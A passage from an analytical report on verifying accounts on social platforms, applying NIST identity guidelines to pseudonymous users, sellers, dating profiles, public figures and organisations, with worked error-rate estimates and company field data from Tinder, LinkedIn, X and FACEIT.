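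Temoshok and colleagues wrote the NIST guidelines for people who use government systems, so a social network has to adapt them. NIST mainly considers what an intruder could do with access to a service. Almost anyone can open an account on a social network, and the harm comes from other users believing what the account shows. The platform should therefore rate the harm someone could do with a false account if users trusted its badge.

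### Five accounts

| Account | Claims that matter | Suitable proof | Excessive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudonymous user | Continuity; humanness and uniqueness if mass accounts are a problem | Strong login; perhaps a personhood credential that allows several accounts | Passport, legal name or portrait |
| Marketplace seller | Identity, continuity; uniqueness, to keep banned sellers out; authority, if selling for a company | Remote ID check or signed credential, and a bank account in the same name | Iris scan; publishing a private seller's home address |
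| Dating profile | Humanness, likeness, continuity | Selfie matched with the photos, and repeated when they change; a signed portrait for stronger assurance | Publishing the legal name |
| Public figure | Identity, likeness, continuity; authority, if in office | ID check, confirmation through a known official channel, strong login | Proof of uniqueness; on-site proofing for minor figures |
| Company or ministry | Authority, continuity | Signed statement, official web domain or government email | Publishing employees' names or faces |

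Most pseudonymous users need no identity proofing, because it does little harm if their names are invented. But the assessment should depend on what an account does, which can change. "Ida Kroll" could start in this group but would leave it once she began recommending vitamins for a company.

A marketplace seller can take money and send nothing, which fits NIST's description of users at IAL2. The platform could reduce this risk by holding each payment until the buyer confirms delivery, and could then accept weaker proof of identity from occasional sellers. Facebook shows its selfie badge in Marketplace, where it may help a buyer recognise the seller at the door. But if an item never arrives, the buyer needs the platform to know the seller's name, which the selfie doesn't provide.

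On a dating app, the face matters more than the name. A romance scam can cost someone their savings, but publishing legal names would help stalkers. The app could check a name privately and show only that the photos match the account holder. Because a generated selfie can match generated photos, the app also needs either good defences against injected video or a government-signed portrait to compare with the selfie.

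An ID check alone is not enough for a public figure, because someone who shares a singer's name could pass with a genuine passport. The platform also needs confirmation from the singer's official website or management. On-site proofing might be worthwhile for a head of government, since a false announcement in their name could move markets, but it would be a lot to ask of a local novelist.

Readers of a company's or ministry's account mainly need to know that the organisation approves of it. NIST tells organisations to document a risk assessment for the outside services they use, and gives social media platforms as an example. A ministry could use that assessment to decide who holds the login and how to revoke their access when they leave.

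### What each mechanism can stop

The ratings below are inferences from how each mechanism works, not measured success rates.

| Mechanism | Copied real people | Invented people | Mass fake accounts | Account transfer | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid tick | Weak | Very weak | Some, through cost | Weak | Low |
| Profile-matched selfie | Good against stolen photos; weaker against generated video | Weak if one generator made the photos and the selfie | Some; better with a search for duplicate faces | None unless repeated | Moderate to high |
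| Remote ID check | Good if the name and face must match the profile | Good on the same condition | Good if the platform links accounts by document | None unless repeated | High |
| On-site proofing | Very good on the same condition | Very good on the same condition | Very good | None unless repeated | High, plus travel |
| Signed credential | Good if the signed name and portrait must match | Good on the same condition | Good if the platform limits accounts per credential | Some, if the phone must sign again | Low to moderate |
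| Personhood credential | Little; a ban may deter repeat offenders | None | Good, though people can rent credentials | Weak | Low in use; high at enrolment if it scans irises |

Three mechanisms are effective against invented people only if the platform compares their results with the profile. That comparison takes little extra work once the platform has a trustworthy portrait.

### A million applicants

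Suppose 1,000,000 people apply for a badge and 1% of the applications (10,000) are false. The check accepts 99% of genuine applications and 7% of false ones, the maximum NIST allows for presentation attacks.

- False badges: 10,000 × 0.07 = 700
- Genuine badges: 990,000 × 0.99 = 980,100
- Genuine people refused: 990,000 × 0.01 = 9,900

About 0.07% of badges, or one in 1,400, are false. The check rejects 9,300 impostors, but more than half of the people it rejects are genuine.

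Even a 0.07% share of false accounts can do harm, because they can contact far more people than honest ones do. If each of the 700 impostors messages 100 strangers a day and each genuine badge holder messages one, about one in 15 of those messages comes from an impostor. The badge may also make the impostors' messages more persuasive. A single false account can do harm if it uses the right name, as in the Eli Lilly case.

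The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Che (2026), in *Facial Differences and Biometric Identity Check Barriers*, reports that one commercial liveness product rejected 0.14% of genuine users in a laboratory, whereas Howard and colleagues estimated 5.4% for a typical system in dim light. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | False badges | Share of all badges | Genuine people refused |
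|---|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | 0.07% | 9,900 |
| 10% of applicants are false | 7,000 | 0.78% | 9,000 |
| Half of false applicants pass, perhaps with injected video | 5,000 | 0.51% | 9,900 |
| 1.7% of false applicants pass | 170 | 0.02% | 9,900 |
| The check rejects 5.4% of genuine applicants | 700 | 0.07% | 53,460 |
| The check rejects 0.14% of genuine applicants | 700 | 0.07% | 1,386 |
| Everyone may try three times, with independent results | About 1,960 | 0.20% | About 1 |

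The last row overstates how much retries help, since someone the software can't recognise will probably fail all three times. Such failures also barely affect the average. If 1,000 applicants had facial differences and the check refused half of them, the overall rejection rate would rise by only about 0.05 percentage points. The certificate for the product with the 0.14% rate includes no separate result for people with facial differences.

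### What companies report from the field

The best field evidence comes from dating apps. Tinder's Face Check requires new users in some markets to record a video selfie. Tinder compares the video with their profile photos and looks for the same face on other accounts. It deletes the video soon after review but keeps an encrypted template of the face.

Match Group's *First-of-Its-Kind Face Check Technology Helps Confirm Users Are Real* (2025) credits Face Check and other recent safety measures with reducing Tinder users' exposure to potential bad actors by over 60% and reports of bad actors by over 40%. The company's *Tinder Sparks Coverage, a Core Engagement Metric for Conversations, Increased 4% Y/Y* (2026) credits Face Check with a reduction of more than 50% in interactions with bad actors. On Hinge, which Match Group also owns, the reduction was only 20–30%, according to the company's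 *Tinder Registrations Returned to Y/Y Growth in March* (2026).

These are large effects, and the company had little reason to publish the weaker Hinge result unless it was real. But Match Group took the measurements itself. It sampled profile views and counted those of accounts engaged in spam, scams or automated activity, so it would have missed any scammer it failed to recognise. Users' reports are a useful cross-check, and they fell less. If exposure fell by 60% and reports by 40%, each remaining exposure produced on average 50% more reports than before. Perhaps the check removed crude bots that few people reported and left more of the skilled scammers.

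Face Check is also mainly an entry requirement, because new users in those markets can't skip it. The results are therefore weak evidence about an optional badge, which leaves unverified accounts in place. EMARKETER's *Facebook’s verified badge passes the trust burden to users* makes the related point that Facebook Verified's value depends on how many people claim it.

LinkedIn's badge is optional, and the figures on it measure popularity more than safety. More than 100 million members have a verification, according to Help Net Security's *LinkedIn wants to make verification a portable trust signal*. The Mainstream (2025) reports that around 60% of verified members have confirmed a workplace, so not all verified members have shown a passport to LinkedIn's partners.

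Verified LinkedIn profiles get roughly 60% more views than others, 30% more connection requests and 50% more engagement on their posts, according to TechSpective (2026). A LinkedIn executive attributes this to members responding to the badge. That may be partly true, but heavy users are also more likely to verify, and they would attract more attention anyway. LinkedIn could separate the two explanations by hiding the badge from a random selection of viewers. If the badge does attract attention, it would also do so for an impostor who obtained one.

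The Profiler, a pseudonymous investigator, is much less impressed, and argues in *I've gotten thousands of fake LinkedIn profiles removed* that LinkedIn's trust signals are easy to mimic. The Profiler claims to have helped remove over 7,000 fake profiles and 53,000 fake jobs since 2023. These counts are also self-reported, and they don't establish how many of the profiles had a genuine badge, but they do show that a platform can have many verified members and still have a lot of fraud.

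### Checking accounts on suspicion

In October 2026 X began asking some accounts to prove that a human runs them. MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness* (2026) quotes the company's criterion, "unusual or automated-looking activity". *X adds liveness check to counter bots* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that users can record a selfie video or use Apple's Face ID or Touch ID, and that X plans to let them wave a hand at the camera instead.

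Proof that a person is present is a sensible requirement for pseudonymous accounts, since X doesn't need a name. With Face ID or Touch ID, it doesn't need a picture of the user's face either. But a successful Touch ID check shows only that somebody who can unlock the device was present. One person could pass this check for many automated accounts, unless X also looks for repeated use of the same device.

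An imperfect test is more useful when a platform applies it only to suspicious accounts than when it tests every applicant. In the million-applicant example, the platform refuses 9,900 genuine people to stop 9,300 impostors. If it instead tested only 10,000 flagged accounts, half of them false, with the same error rates, it would stop 4,650 false accounts and refuse 50 genuine users. But about 6.6% of the accounts that passed would still be false, so passing such a test shouldn't earn an account a badge.

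The benefit depends on accurate flags. In September, Ngugi (2026) reported in *X Is Fighting AI Bots, but Real Users Are Getting Caught Too* that X's efforts against bots were increasingly affecting genuine users. In October, the Japanese blogger Spiegel (2026) described one such experience in *𝕏 に人間と認められなかったので活動を停止します* (roughly, "X didn't accept me as human, so I'm stopping"). Spiegel had only ever used X in a web browser, but after signing out had to continue in the phone app. Spiegel tried the app on a tablet, was asked for a biometric check and gave up. Without signing in, Spiegel couldn't even delete the account.

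One anecdote can't show how common this is, but it shows why NIST wants abandonment counted separately. If X treated every account that never completed the check as a bot, it would wrongly count this blogger as a bot it had caught.

Unlike X, some services check directly whether an account has changed hands. The gaming platform FACEIT asks for a new selfie when an account looks suspicious, for instance after rapid changes of region, and compares it with the original verification. FACEIT's *Verification Selfie Recheck FAQ* lists the purchase of pre-verified profiles as one reason for the recheck.

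FACEIT's *Verification Selfie Recheck Guide* allows five automated attempts and lists poor lighting, glasses and headsets among the common reasons for failure. Google's *Take steps to gain access to certain features and services* is stricter, requiring users who fail its selfie video twice to wait 30 days. If an impostor had an independent 7% chance of passing each attempt, five attempts would give about a 30% chance of success and two about 13.5%. But a month is a long time for an honest user to wait because of poor lighting, so Google's limit would work better with a human review in the meantime.

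### One tick or several labels

A single tick is easy to recognise but doesn't show users which claim the platform checked. Even professionals can misread it. EMARKETER describes Facebook Verified as confirming a user's identity, although the published check involves neither a name nor a document.

Replacing the tick with words helps only if the words are accurate. WHOOP, which makes fitness trackers, launched a social feature in November 2026 and called it "the most verifiably human network ever launched". Rijo (2026), in *WHOOP Humans lets 3 million members share health data with friends*, points out that the claim rests on sensor data and that the announcement describes no identity check. A heartbeat is decent evidence that somebody wore the device, but it doesn't show who they were or whether a person wrote the comments.

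A more precise label might read "Face matched profile photos, May 2026" or "Account approved by Fennick, valid until June 2027". The method shows users what they can rely on, and the date lets them discount an old check. On Instagram, a date would also help users tell apart badges that Meta granted under different rules.

There is a good case against showing several such labels at once. People scroll quickly, and more than half of the people Xiao and colleagues surveyed misunderstood the criteria for Twitter's single blue tick. Journalists overlooked the words "fan page" on the false Mia Goth profile. Six labels would take up space, and users might just count them, so an account with three irrelevant checks could look safer than an account with one relevant check. People who couldn't obtain every label might look suspicious.

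No published experiment appears to settle the choice, but a platform could avoid much of the clutter by showing only the claim that matters for each kind of account. A dating profile would carry a label about the photos, and a company page would carry one about authority to speak for the company. Users could tap the label to see the date and method of the check, along with any other checks. A platform should test these labels against a plain tick by asking users what each badge means and whether they would trust an impostor who had it.

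Expiry dates deal with accounts that change hands. If one badged account in 1,000 changes hands each year, the million-applicant platform would gain about 980 outdated badges in the first year, more than the 700 that got past the original check. A company's badge can reasonably expire when its authorisation does. For personal accounts, annual expiry would mean re-checking every honest user, so it may be better to keep the date visible and ask for a new check only after a suspicious change.

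Frequent renewals also give scammers a message to imitate. EMARKETER cites a McAfee finding that 27% of adults worldwide have encountered a "verify your account" scam on a social platform. Platforms should therefore ask for renewal only inside their own apps and tell users never to follow a link in a message.

People whom the software rejects need another way to verify their identity. Che describes a survey of people with facial differences in which 58% of those who had tried passport e-gates said the gates worked only sometimes, occasionally or never. In 2025 India's Supreme Court ordered alternatives to identity checks that require blinking. Meta's *How are we using facial recognition technology to confirm your identity?* describes similar alternatives. If the software finds no match, or the user declines facial recognition, staff may review the selfie or ID, or Meta may ask for other evidence.

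Appeals need a manageable amount of staff time, but they also need protection against fraud. If all 19,200 people refused in the main example appealed and each case took 15 minutes, the reviews would take 4,800 hours, or a year's work for two to three full-time employees. If reviewers wrongly accepted 5% of the 9,300 impostors among those appealing, they would add 465 false badges to the original 700. NIST requires organisations to guard the appeals process against identity fraud.
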